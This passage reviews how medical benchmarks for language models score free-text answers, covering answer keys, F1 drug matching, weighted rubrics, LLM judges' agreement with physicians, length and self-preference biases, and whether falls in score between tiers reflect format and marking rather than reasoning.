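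One alternative is to rate every plausible action separately. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) did this for 100 real cases in which a doctor wrote to a specialist for advice. It listed 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular antibiotic for five days. Three specialists rated how far the benefit of each action outweighed its harm. The answer key marks acceptable alternatives, so a model can choose either of two suitable drugs. For actions that the panel judged clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time.

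An answer key can accept several right answers and still be strict. NOHARM counts the omission of a necessary action as an error, and by that standard doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases. The models, tested mostly in May and June 2026, made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. The method is laborious, requiring 12,747 ratings for 100 cases. Bergamaschi and colleagues use a less laborious version, in which a language model rates each complete plan on a four-point scale of appropriateness.

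For the T4a patient, a benchmark could accept all three of the centres' choices and still reject a plan that used a drug she could not tolerate. The item could then test whether a model's answer reflects that the evidence leaves the choice open, and whether it explains to her the possible benefits and risks of oxaliplatin, including lasting numbness in her hands and feet.

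## How are free-text recommendations scored?

A program can score a multiple-choice answer by comparing letters, but a written recommendation must first be interpreted. For example, the reference treatment for a patient with metastatic colorectal cancer might be fluorouracil (5-FU) plus bevacizumab, an antibody that stops tumours growing new blood vessels. A model instead recommends bevacizumab plus capecitabine, a tablet that the body converts into 5-FU. A program comparing drug names finds one match out of two. A rubric gives points for each sound element of the advice, and a language model asked for an overall grade might give full marks.

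### Matching against a structured answer

ODBB, the oncology benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, has a deterministic scorer, a program that applies fixed rules and always scores the same answer the same way. Models must put their answers into named fields, such as the decision, the next step and any information still needed. The program repairs small faults, such as a misspelt field name. If it still can't read an answer, it records a technical failure and excludes the answer from the accuracy figure, whereas NPCBench counts an unreadable answer as wrong.

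For the case reports, the program turns the model's regimen and the reference regimen into lists of standard drug names. It then calculates

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{drugs in both lists}}{\text{drugs the model named}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{drugs in both lists}}{\text{drugs in the reference}}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

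Precision falls when the model adds drugs, recall falls when it omits them, and F1 is high only if both are high. In the example, precision and recall are both 0.5, so F1 is also 0.5. The program also compares drug classes. Capecitabine and 5-FU are both fluoropyrimidines, so F1 by class is 1.0.

The official verdict uses exact drug names. An answer is correct if its F1 is at least 0.67, it has the same treatment aim as the reference, and it includes no drug that the reference rules out. Other answers with an F1 above zero are partially correct. These are some possible answers when the reference is 5-FU plus bevacizumab:

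| Model's answer | Precision | Recall | F1 by drug | F1 by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capecitabine + bevacizumab | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5-FU alone | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 5-FU + bevacizumab + panitumumab | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

An answer can pass the threshold with an added drug but not with a substituted one. Trials found that adding an anti-EGFR antibody such as panitumumab to chemotherapy with bevacizumab made the cancer progress sooner, yet that answer passes unless the reference explicitly rules the drug out. The capecitabine answer fails, though many oncologists would accept it. 5-FU alone misses the threshold by 0.003, so rounding could change the result.

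Matching by class would fix the capecitabine problem, but it would also accept capecitabine for patients for whom it is unsuitable, such as those who have severe kidney disease or can't swallow tablets. The choice of matching method can also affect rankings. In May 2026, GLM-5 ranked sixth of nine models by exact name and last by class, although the four lowest exact-name scores were within a point of each other.

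ODBB uses different rules for its guideline items. When the right response is to ask for information, the program uses a dictionary of synonyms to match the model's requests to the reference list, then calculates F1 again. Common words such as "status" count for less, so a request for "performance status" gets little credit when the missing fact is "RAS status". Unnecessary requests also lower the score. If the reference list is RAS and BRAF, a model that requests those two plus three other results has perfect recall but a precision of 0.4, for an F1 of 0.57.

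When the right response is an action, the program compares the wording of the model's next step with the guideline's and requires an overlap of at least 0.35. Suppose the reference is "refer for resection of liver metastases" and overlap is the share of its four main words that appear in the answer. "Ask a surgeon to remove the deposits in her liver" shares one word and scores 0.25, so it fails. "No resection of liver metastases" shares three and scores 0.75, which meets the threshold. ODBB therefore has a separate check for answers that use the right words to recommend the opposite.

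To validate the program, two oncologists reviewed its verdicts on a sample of 225 items. They agreed with 228 of 245 verdicts (93%), and their individual kappas with the program were 0.939 and 0.790. But they could see the reference answer and the program's verdict when they gave their own, which probably raised agreement. On the 25 items that both reviewed, their kappa with each other was 0.757, lower than either one's kappa with the program.

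All the disagreements were about whether an answer was partially or fully correct. They could therefore change ODBB's count of unsolved items, which are those no model got fully correct. On 481 of the 845 unsolved items, all nine models were marked partially correct. One oncologist would have raised about 3% of partial verdicts to correct, and the other 9%. If those changes fell at random, at least one of the nine answers would become correct on 22% of the 481 items under the first oncologist's standard and 57% under the second's. The true figures are probably much lower, because the partial answers on unsolved items contained little of the reference content. Still, a small error rate in single verdicts can produce a large error rate in a finding that depends on nine of them.

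### Rubrics of separate criteria

A rubric can give credit for good advice in any wording. For Med Evidence Bench, Zhao, Yang and colleagues wrote rubrics for 1,217 open-ended items, with an average of five criteria per item. Each criterion describes one thing an answer should contain or avoid and is weighted by clinical importance. The team linked each medical claim to the exact passage that supports it in a guideline or other vetted source. Anyone who disputes a criterion can check the passage, and when a guideline changes, the team can find the criteria that depend on it.

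The main score is the share of available points that a model earns, except that a safety-critical error cancels all the points for that item:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i g_i P_i}{\sum_i D_i}$$

Here *P<sub>i</sub>* is the number of points the answer to item *i* earns and *D<sub>i</sub>* is the number available. The factor *g<sub>i</sub>* is 0 if the answer contains a safety-critical error and 1 otherwise.

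A rubric of this kind for the RAS vignette might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Points out that the RAS result is missing | 4 |
| Requests KRAS and NRAS testing before cetuximab | 4 |
| Says that chemotherapy can start alone if she cannot wait | 2 |
| Recommends starting cetuximab without the result | Safety-critical error |

An answer that meets the first two criteria earns 8 of 10 points. If the model also earns all 5 points on a second, shorter item, its score is 13/15, or 0.87. If its first answer had also recommended starting cetuximab that day, the score would be 5/15, or 0.33.

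This rule prevents a model from making up for dangerous advice with good advice elsewhere in the answer, but it is crude because an error with a small penalty cancels as many points as a potentially fatal one. The number of points lost also depends on the rest of the answer, since a model that had earned only one point loses only one. NPCBench's smaller deductions distinguish minor errors from major ones but can leave a dangerous answer with a good score.

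Answers can also lose points for leaving out things the question never asked for. Some criteria in Med Evidence Bench require the model to state a rule and name its source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt only asks for an interpretation of the case. A model could therefore reach the right conclusion and still lose points for not giving a reference. On the items built from laboratory records, the ten models averaged 16.5% of the points for finding and citing the relevant evidence and 36.6% of those for applying it.

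Rubrics, like answer keys, need to fit the country. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench for Japan, replacing details such as foreign emergency numbers, blood pressure categories and drugs. They then graded 18 models with both the adapted rubrics and a plain machine translation. Among criteria whose text had changed, 17.7% of verdicts flipped, compared with 7.3% when the same criteria were simply graded again. The models' ranking stayed broadly the same, so a leaderboard can be stable even when many verdicts on individual answers are wrong.

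### Checking the grader

When there are thousands of answers, an LLM judge usually checks whether each one meets each criterion. Med Evidence Bench uses gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, at a setting that allows some randomness, so its verdicts may change between runs, unlike those of ODBB's program.

Three senior physicians checked the judge on 159 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers to the laboratory items, which required 1,296 judgments. The judge agreed with the majority of the physicians on 94.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.861 and a macro-F1 of 0.930. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria, which is useful here because the answers failed most criteria. The published figures imply that a judge that marked every criterion as unmet would have been right about 73% of the time but would have had a macro-F1 of only about 0.42.

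The individual physicians had an average macro-F1 of 0.904 when compared with their colleagues, so the judge did about as well as a physician. Both the physicians and the judge did worse on criteria that required clinical judgement. When grading whether an answer had applied evidence correctly to the patient, the individual physicians had kappas from 0.48 to 0.69, and the judge had a kappa of 0.70. All the kappas were above 0.9 for calculations.

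The judge did slightly worse than the physicians at detecting safety-critical errors, where a mistake matters most. The published rates imply that the judge and the physicians agreed on 14 such errors and disagreed on six other possible ones. In each of those six cases, the answer either keeps its points or scores zero for the whole item, depending on whose judgment is used.

The check covered only one model's answers and none of the benchmark's short vignettes, so good agreement on the rest is an assumption. That assumption may not hold, because agreement between the same judge model and physicians was much lower on NPCBench's consultations. The two benchmarks differ in criteria, prompts and checking procedures, so a judge validated on one rubric needs to be checked again on another.

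### The advantage of longer answers

A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. To measure the effect of length on scores, Zhao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, normal and detailed answers to 406 of the open-ended items. On average, the score rose by 0.058 for every 1,000 extra characters.

The team used this figure to adjust the scores of all ten models, deducting points for answers longer than the typical one and adding points for shorter answers. On the short vignettes, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, whose answers averaged 2,181 characters, fell from 0.453 to 0.407. Kimi-K3, whose answers averaged 933 characters, rose from 0.442 to 0.456. Doubao dropped from second place to fourth, Kimi rose from fourth to second, and four of the other eight models moved by one place. The ranking on the laboratory items did not change.

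The adjustment may not be fairer, because a detailed answer may include a drug interaction or a follow-up test that a concise one leaves out, and the rubric should reward that. But a doctor has to read the whole answer, and a model can also meet criteria by listing as many tests as possible. The team reports both scores, which shows how much a model's position depends on length. A rubric can also discourage padding by deducting points for unnecessary tests, much as precision does in ODBB.

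### Averaging a checklist with an overall grade

Some qualities of a good plan, such as whether it puts the urgent steps first, are hard to break into criteria, so a benchmark can ask an LLM judge to grade the answer as a whole. *RESPClinBench* (Bian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines such a grade with a checklist for 623 cases adapted from respiratory patients' records. Of these, 427 are about chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease with sudden flare-ups, and 196 are about lung nodules seen on CT scans.

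Physicians broke each reference answer into separate clinical actions. Action recall is the percentage of those actions that the model's answer mentions. The judge also grades the answer on six aspects, including medication safety for COPD and clarity for both diseases, and the team converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100. The final score is the average of the two:

$$\text{final score} = \frac{\text{action recall} + \text{judge's grade}}{2}$$

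An answer that covers 40% of the actions and gets a grade of 90 scores 65, the same as an answer that gets 65 on both measures. The first answer may be a polished plan that leaves out most of the care the patient needs.

This kind of imbalance was common. Seven models answered every case, and Bian and colleagues published the results in August 2026. The component averages below are calculated from the published final scores and gaps.

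| | COPD | Lung nodules |
|---|---|---|
| Average action recall | 51.9 | 60.0 |
| Average judge's grade | 84.3 | 79.4 |
| Average final score | 68.1 | 69.7 |
| Correlation between recall and grade | 0.09 | 0.22 |

The typical COPD answer covered about half the expected actions but scored 84. Clarity was the highest-rated aspect for both diseases, while non-drug care, such as rehabilitation and vaccination, was the lowest-rated for COPD. The near-zero correlation between coverage and grade means that the two measures barely agree on which answers are better, though the high grades could be justified if some omitted actions matter little.

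The two measures also have unequal influence on the final score, despite their equal weights. For both diseases, final scores correlated with action recall at more than 0.9, presumably because the judge's grades varied less from answer to answer. The grade supplies more than half of the points a typical answer earns but has little effect on how answers rank.

### Safety inside or outside the score

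RESPClinBench reports safety problems separately from the final score, as flags that the judge raises. In the COPD cases, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and GPT-5.4 had similar final scores (69.1 and 68.4), but the judge flagged a medication-safety risk in 17% of Qwen's answers and 40% of GPT-5.4's.

The score only weakly reflects how dangerous an answer is. COPD answers with a medication-safety flag averaged 65.5, compared with 69.0 for the rest. Nodule answers that the judge considered a serious medical risk averaged 53.6, compared with 71.1 for the others. Overdiagnosis, such as treating a nodule as cancer on too little evidence, made no significant difference to nodule scores.

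If RESPClinBench gave zero to every answer with a medication-safety flag, as Med Evidence Bench does for safety-critical errors, the average COPD score would fall from 68 to about 50. Most of that drop would come from the scoring rule, and it would depend on the flags being right. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can be biased and that its verdicts still need human validation. Until physicians have checked the flags, reporting them separately is safer, provided readers look at them as well as the ranking.

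### A judge's preference for its own answers

A language model that grades other models may also be grading its own answers or those of a related model. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested this with 620 questions that US doctors had asked in their work. Eight models answered every question, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written them.

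A judge might rank its own answer first because that answer is the best, so the team compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave its own answers an average rank of 1.7, while the other judges gave them 4.7. Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answers first, but the other judges also ranked them about second on average, so the quality of its answers explains most of its apparent self-preference.

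A judge's bias toward its own answers doesn't always show up in its absolute scores. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of the competing answers, because it generally gave low scores and gave its competitors even lower ones.

The problem occurred even though the models' names were hidden. Showing the names reduced the effect slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on a sample of 200 questions. Removing the five grading criteria also made little difference. The judges may prefer answers in their own style. They also preferred longer answers, with a doubling in length associated with a gain of 1.31 places. The team has not finished its physician review, so it is not yet known which judges' rankings are closest to doctors' rankings.

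Yes-or-no criteria make grading less subjective, but they don't remove a judge model's bias toward its own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found this bias in the grading of HealthBench, where one small Gemma model overestimated its own score by nearly 11 points. The Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves. A sensible precaution is to choose a judge from a company whose models aren't in the test. Med Evidence Bench only partly does this, because its judge and one of the ten models it grades, GPT-5.6 Sol, both come from OpenAI. The physicians' check covered only DeepSeek's answers, so it can't show whether this helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

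### How closely judges agree with doctors

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 134 studies that used language models as judges. In 13 studies that reported raw agreement with experts, agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. In ten that reported kappa, the median was 0.78. Judges generally did better with narrow, well-defined criteria than with open-ended grading.

These figures depend heavily on how agreement is measured. In one study, a judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51%. In another, raw agreement of 80% corresponded to a kappa of 0.59, because one rating was much more common than the others.

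Doctors' agreement with each other is the natural standard for a judge. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) compared nine judges with ten physicians on short answers to 3,800 questions. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus, compared with 0.709 for individual physicians. Longer consultations are harder to grade, and two physicians applying the same criteria in JHealthBench-L had a kappa of only 0.51. A judge that matches a doctor on such a task still grades single answers unreliably, although its errors may average out over many answers if they don't favour particular models.

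The physicians and judges in the German study could also decline to grade an answer. The physicians declined more often on questions they found difficult, but seven of the nine judges declined in about 0.5% of cases or fewer. A benchmark therefore can't rely on most of these judges to flag answers that need a human grader. It could instead send answers to a physician when two judges disagree or when a safety-critical criterion is in doubt.

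An overall agreement figure can also hide poor agreement on the criteria that matter most. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion, citing a study in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of judges agreed with clinicians least often on clinical safety. Their safety ratings were still within one point of each other 79% of the time, but one point may separate a safe answer from an unsafe one.

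Adding judges makes the verdict more stable but not necessarily more accurate. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), clinicians and four LLM judges assessed whether answers expressed enough uncertainty when a case lacked important facts. On a sample of 50 items, all four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. Combining the judges' votes and counting a tie as a pass did not bring the result closer to the clinicians' view, but requiring all four to approve looked more promising. For an item like the RAS vignette, a lenient panel could pass an answer that mentions the missing test but recommends cetuximab anyway.

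## What does a fall in score from one tier to the next show?

All ten models tested on Med Evidence Bench answered at least 97% of its guideline questions correctly, but none earned even half of the points for interpreting patients' laboratory reports. The subject matter, answer format and marking all change between the tiers, and any of these changes can lower a score by itself. The usual explanation, that models know the guidelines but cannot apply them, may also explain part of the fall.

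### The levels of Med Evidence Bench

The benchmark covers many diseases, but its levels resemble the tiers of a single-disease benchmark. The lowest has 319 multiple-choice questions about what a named guideline recommends. The middle level has 852 standard scenarios. Each describes a patient in a few lines, states the clinical question and includes only the facts needed to answer it. The top level has 365 scenarios built from real laboratory reports, with the irrelevant results left in. These prompts are about seven times as long on average, and the model has to identify the problem itself. One report, for a patient with fatty liver disease, contains the values needed to calculate FIB-4, an index of liver scarring based on age, two liver enzymes and the platelet count.

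The models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 on the guideline questions. The table shows the share of available points they earned on the other two levels, where a safety-critical error cancels all the points for an item.

| Model | Version | Standard scenarios | Laboratory reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 | June 2026 | 0.658 | 0.374 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | June 2026 | 0.453 | 0.252 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | September 2026 | 0.448 | 0.213 |
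| Kimi-K3 | July 2026 | 0.442 | 0.345 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 0.378 | 0.226 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.374 | 0.313 |
| OpenEvidence | used in May 2026 | 0.363 | 0.447 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 0.322 | 0.328 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | August 2026 | 0.318 | 0.253 |
| Spark X2 | February 2026 | 0.292 | 0.182 |

The averages are 0.40 and 0.29. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models recalled guidelines almost perfectly but made limited use of evidence for individual patients, though they warn against attributing the differences to difficulty alone. OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for clinicians, scored higher on the laboratory reports than on the standard scenarios. That would be very unlikely if the top level were just a harder version of the middle one.

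### What else changes between the levels

Models choose an option at the lowest tier and write free text at the other two. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues measured the effect of format in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) by restructuring exam questions without changing their subject. In some, the model had to list every true statement instead of choosing among ready-made combinations. In others, the team replaced the right answer with "none of the answers is correct". Qwen3.5-122B, the best of 21 models, got 77.3% of the original questions right and 47.0% of the altered ones.

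This 30-point fall is about as large as the average loss Nananukul and Kejriwal found when they removed the answer choices from general exams. Some of the fall comes from stricter marking, because a list with one statement missing counts as wrong. A change of format can also raise a score. MediPhi, a small medical model, did better on the altered Polish questions than on the originals, but only because it tended to choose "none of the answers is correct".

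The subject matter of Med Evidence Bench also changes between levels. Questions about medication make up 23% of the guideline items and 5% of the laboratory items. At the laboratory level, every model scored at least 0.667 on acute pancreatitis, while the average on six autoimmune cases was 0.023. A different choice of diseases could therefore change the laboratory average by more than 0.11, which is the gap between it and the average for the standard scenarios.

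A change in marking criteria can lower the score even when the answers stay the same. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), two clinicians judged 300 answers on topics where medical guidance had changed. They found that 92.3% recognised the revision, 79.3% were clinically correct and 52.0% fully incorporated the new recommendation. At least 82 answers were therefore correct but incomplete, and a benchmark could count them as successes or failures.

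### Where the models lost points

Zhao and colleagues assigned each criterion on the laboratory level to a stage of reasoning. These are the shares of points that the ten models earned, leaving out a separate check for dangerous errors, which were rare:

| Stage | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant findings | 77.0% | 58.3–88.0% |
| Calculating scores and indices | 39.2% | 19.1–62.4% |
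| Matching the findings to evidence | 16.5% | 9.0–34.4% |
| Applying the evidence to the patient | 36.6% | 20.7–70.2% |
| Recommending next steps | 16.0% | 8.2–24.6% |

Misreading the reports explains little of the loss, since the models found most of the relevant abnormalities. Part of the loss comes from the matching stage, which requires models to cite a source, usually a Chinese guideline, without being prompted. Every model scored higher on applying evidence than on matching it, so the models probably used some rules without citing them. But if all criteria carried equal points, dropping the matching stage would raise the average score only from about 33% to 40%, before any deductions for safety-critical errors.

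The wording of the prompt may partly explain the low scores for applying evidence and recommending next steps. A model that interprets a report correctly and stops has done what the prompt asked but earns no points for next steps. In NPC-RubricBench, quality also fell when the prompt asked a broad question instead of naming the task. Asking the model afterwards "What should happen next?" would show whether it could have made the recommendation.

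The published averages also allow a rough comparison of similar criteria on the two upper levels. Both levels have criteria for clinical reasoning, such as reaching a conclusion about the patient's diagnosis or risk. If these criteria carry similar numbers of points, the models earned 70% to 75% of those points in the standard scenarios and about 38% in the laboratory reports. For finding and citing evidence, the figures are just under 30% in the scenarios and about 16% in the laboratory reports, where the criteria also cover next steps.

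In the standard scenarios, the models usually reached the right conclusion and lost most of their points on the supporting evidence. This fits poorly with the claim that they can't apply what they know. The claim fits the laboratory reports better, because the reasoning score roughly halves when the model has to find the problem itself, although the diseases and the calculations also differ.

The overall scores understate this second fall. The laboratory rubrics include 390 criteria for picking out relevant findings. The models scored well on these, and the standard scenarios have no such criteria. Without these criteria, the laboratory average would be about 24% instead of 33%.

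Another way to check whether models fail to use what they know is to compare the reasoning and the decision in the same answer. In ODBB, the oncology benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that models mentioned the correct next step in their reasoning but did not reflect it in their final decision in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model. These rates are much smaller than the falls in score between tiers, though this method can't detect knowledge that a model never wrote down.

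### Comparing rankings between tiers

A tiered benchmark could still be useful if it showed that different models are best at different tiers. The guideline level of Med Evidence Bench can't help much with this because the models' scores are so close, ranging from 311 to 318 questions right. The 95% intervals for the lowest and highest scores overlap (0.951 to 0.987 and 0.982 to 0.999), and two or three outdated answer keys could change the ranking.

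The models' ranking changes a good deal between the two upper levels. Qwen3.8-Max drops from third to ninth, and OpenEvidence rises from seventh to first. The rank correlation is 0.19, where 0 means unrelated orders and −1 means reversed ones. With only ten models, the 95% interval runs from −0.51 to 0.73, so the true relationship could be anything from a partial reversal to fairly strong agreement.

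Removing a single model can change the result. The correlation is 0.35 without OpenEvidence, which the team had to use through its website, and −0.12 without Spark X2, which came last on both levels. Narrowing the interval to about 0.2 on either side would require roughly a hundred models.

The correlation also depends on how much the models differ in ability. MedGUIDE reports a much higher correlation, 0.85, between its vignettes and a general exam, but its models ranged from GPT-4.1 to the tiny Llama 3.2 1B, and almost any test would rank GPT-4.1 above Llama. Ten models from the same year are harder to separate, so their order can change between tiers even if the tiers measure much the same ability.

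### Liver, pancreas and biliary disease

Narrowing a benchmark's subject removes some of the variation between diseases, but the scoring can still change from one tier to the next. In *ClinBench-HPB*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested 26 models on diseases of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. The benchmark has 3,535 multiple-choice questions and 337 cases that the model must diagnose in free text. The cases come from journals (120), case-sharing websites (167) and a hospital (50).

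DeepSeek-R1 scored highest on the questions, at 84.0%. On the hospital cases, the best model found every diagnosis for 22.0% of patients and the worst for 1.5%. Li and colleagues conclude that commercial models fail at real-world diagnosis in this field. However, the number of diagnoses per patient also rises, from 1.46 in the journal cases to 3.68 in the website cases and 7.86 in the hospital cases.

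| Model | Measure | Journal | Website | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Diagnoses found | 47.6% | 82.6% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Patients with every diagnosis found | 32.7% | 54.8% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Diagnoses found | 60.3% | 80.9% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Patients with every diagnosis found | 50.0% | 50.4% | 13.5% |
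| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Diagnoses found | 44.3% | 72.0% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Patients with every diagnosis found | 31.9% | 37.9% | 9.0% |

Each of the 26 models found a larger share of the diagnoses in the hospital cases than in the journal cases, but found every diagnosis for a smaller share of the hospital patients than of the journal patients. Which tier looks harder therefore depends on the measure. If every patient had 7.86 diagnoses and a model had a 74% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it would find all of them in about 9% of patients. DeepSeek-V3 did better than that, probably because some patients had far fewer diagnoses.

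One hospital patient, a 52-year-old man with gallbladder cancer, has ten diagnoses in the reference answer. They include gallstones, the cancer's spread to his liver, narrowed coronary arteries and a pouch in the wall of his duodenum. A model that found all of them except the pouch would fail this case. However, the scoring counts only the reference diagnoses an answer contains, so adding wrong ones does not lower the score.

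Scores also vary widely within the question tier. GPT-4o got 88.9% of the English questions right and 59.4% of the Chinese ones. A language model wrote most of the English questions from source texts, while the Chinese ones came mainly from exams and practice papers. The source and language of the questions can therefore change a score by almost 30 points within the same tier.

### Assessment and plan for the same patient

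*Benchmarking General-Purpose and Medical AI Large Language Models for Clinical Assessment*, a study of Parkinson's disease, gives better evidence of a real gap because the models had to both assess the situation and recommend a plan, in free text, for each of the same 45 clinical queries. Two specialists in training rated the answers of OpenEvidence and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, and a senior specialist settled disagreements between the raters.

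| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate assessment | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| Appropriate plan | 48.9% | 57.8% |
| Both appropriate | 46.7% | 55.6% |
| Severe error in the assessment | 6.7% | 8.9% |
| Severe error in the plan | 26.7% | 26.7% |

Gemini assessed 36 of the 45 queries appropriately but gave an appropriate plan for only 21 of those. OpenEvidence assessed 39 appropriately and gave an appropriate plan for 25 of them. Most of the inappropriate plans therefore came after an appropriate assessment, so misunderstanding the patient can't explain them.

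Differences in patients and answer format can't explain the gap either. Plans might still be harder to get right because they contain more decisions and because specialists often disagree about treatment even when they agree on the diagnosis. Without plans written by neurologists and rated the same way, it is uncertain how much of the gap is specific to models.

### When the early steps score lowest

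Scores don't always fall as a case moves from diagnosis towards treatment. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) took 21 models step by step through 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a reference work for clinicians. The models, tested in 2025, included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They did worst on differential diagnosis (listing the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms), better on management, and best on the final diagnosis.

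Rao and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to settle on a single answer too early, but the scoring could also explain it. A response earned full credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. A model that judged each option correctly 95% of the time would get a ten-option question fully right only about 60% of the time, if its errors were independent. A differential diagnosis has several correct options, while a final diagnosis often has one. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* found a similar difference, with 77% accuracy on questions with one correct answer and 51% on those with several.

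Models often failed to get more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions fully right. Yet in the study's regression, accuracy on these questions was only 8 percentage points lower than on diagnostic testing and 21 points lower than on final diagnosis. The accuracy figure apparently includes partial credit, which makes the weakness look much smaller.

The study combines the five types of question into one score by plotting a model's accuracies on a five-sided chart and measuring the area. This is equivalent to

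$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{5}\left(s_1s_2 + s_2s_3 + s_3s_4 + s_4s_5 + s_5s_1\right)$$

where *s<sub>1</sub>* to *s<sub>5</sub>* are the accuracies as proportions. A model with 90% accuracy on everything scores 0.81, and one with 80% scores 0.64. The models' scores are further apart than their accuracies (0.64 to 0.78, compared with 0.81 to 0.90), but this largely reflects the multiplication. The two measures rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98.

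Bergamaschi and colleagues found nearly the reverse pattern in November 2026. Their strongest Gemini models approached or exceeded 90% on differential diagnosis and complications, and did worst on treatment. They accepted clinically appropriate alternatives when scoring, rather than requiring an exact set of options. Their models were also newer, and Rao and colleagues had turned off optional reasoning settings, so scoring may not explain the whole difference. Because the weakest step differs between the two studies, neither result can be treated as a fixed property of language models.

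### Clinicians taking the same test

A fall in score suggests a weakness specific to models only if competent clinicians don't show the same fall. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2026) gave three models and two physicians 125 questions from a Chinese qualifying exam in prenatal ultrasound. The models answered the questions in March and April 2026. One physician was a chief physician with more than 15 years of experience in the field, and the other was an attending physician with five to eight.

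| Question type | Chief physician | Attending physician | ChatGPT-5 | Grok-4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall (21) | 90% | 90% | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| Single vignettes (20) | 95% | 65% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Linked questions on one case (47) | 94% | 77% | 89% | 96% | 91% |

Between factual recall and the vignettes, the models' scores fell by an average of 29 points, and the attending physician's score fell by about 25. The models also did well on the linked questions, which, like the vignettes, require clinical reasoning. Both results count against Guo and colleagues' description of the models as "knowledge giants, clinical apprentices".

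The chief physician answered five more vignette questions correctly than Grok-4. Even if the chief physician got every question right that Grok-4 did, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.06, so chance could plausibly explain the difference. Two physicians are also too few to represent their levels of experience. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the clinicians' scores fell nearly as steeply as DeepSeek-V3's from the lowest level to the highest.

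Comparisons with models should also be fair to clinicians. In the study by Bergamaschi and colleagues, nine primary care physicians wrote plans that fully met the reference standard in 50.5% of 200 scenarios. More than half of the scenarios concerned hospital or specialist care, and the physicians lost credit mostly for omissions. Doctors usually write short notes that set out the next priorities, so a comparison should specify how complete a plan has to be.

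### Designing a fair comparison

A fair comparison would test each recommendation at every tier, with the same answer format and success criterion. Tan and colleagues tested the same recommendations twice in CPGBench, but their recognition task doesn't require a model to recall the advice.

For the RAS rule, every tier could use a free-text question and give credit for requesting a complete RAS result before cetuximab. The factual question would ask what a doctor needs to know about the tumour before prescribing the drug. The vignette would describe a patient with no RAS result and ask what should happen next. The patient record would contain only the incomplete result, followed by the same question as in the vignette. Each question needs a separate session, because the factual question would otherwise cue the answer to the other two.

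The designer can then compare the answers for each recommendation instead of subtracting one average from another. Suppose a model answers questions on 100 recommendations with these results:

| | Correct in the vignette | Wrong in the vignette |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the factual question | 68 | 22 |
| Wrong on the factual question | 2 | 8 |

The overall score falls from 90% to 70%, and the table shows 22 recommendations that the model recalled but did not use. With 100 recommendations, the 95% interval for the 20-point fall runs from about 11 to 29 points. Running each question several times would show how many of the 22 failures come from random variation in the model's answers.

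The next step is to repeat the vignettes with the recommendation in the prompt. If the model then answers 15 of the 22 correctly, it could apply those rules but had not recalled them. The other seven suggest that the model misapplied the rule or that the vignette is faulty. In the scenarios from Bergamaschi and colleagues, supplying a short extract of the relevant guidance raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score from 83.1% to 96.2%. That removed about three-quarters of its failures, but the extract contained much of what the grader checked for, and the grader was also Gemini 3.8 Flash.

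Several clinicians who treat the disease should answer the same questions as the model under the same conditions. If they also recall 90 recommendations but use only 70 in the vignettes, the fall is probably due to the vignettes. If they use 88, the model has a weakness that specialists don't share.

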